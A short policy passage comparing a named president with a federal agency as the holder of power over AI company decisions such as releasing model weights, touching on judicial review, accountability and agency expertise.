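Giving a right to a named president, as the US Steel charter does, lets one person decide within hours, which matters when a company is about to publish model weights. Voters also know whom to blame, which is harder to tell when an agency decides.

Courts have less power over a president than over agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging arbitrary agency decisions, doesn't cover the president's own acts. In the California case, Anthropic won its claims under that law against Hegseth's two measures, but lost its claim that Trump's directive exceeded his powers. Its free-speech claim succeeded against all three actions. Presidents are also exempt from the federal law that makes it a crime for officials to take part in government matters that affect their own finances.

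Naming one president also gives managers more reason to win that person's favour than to improve their test results, and a company that expects a refusal may wait for the next administration. An agency keeps files, follows written procedures and can employ people who understand a biological-risk test. It isn't fully independent, since a president can dismiss its leaders, as Trump did with a nuclear regulator in 2025. A statute could give the decision to an agency and let the president overrule it only in a signed, published order.
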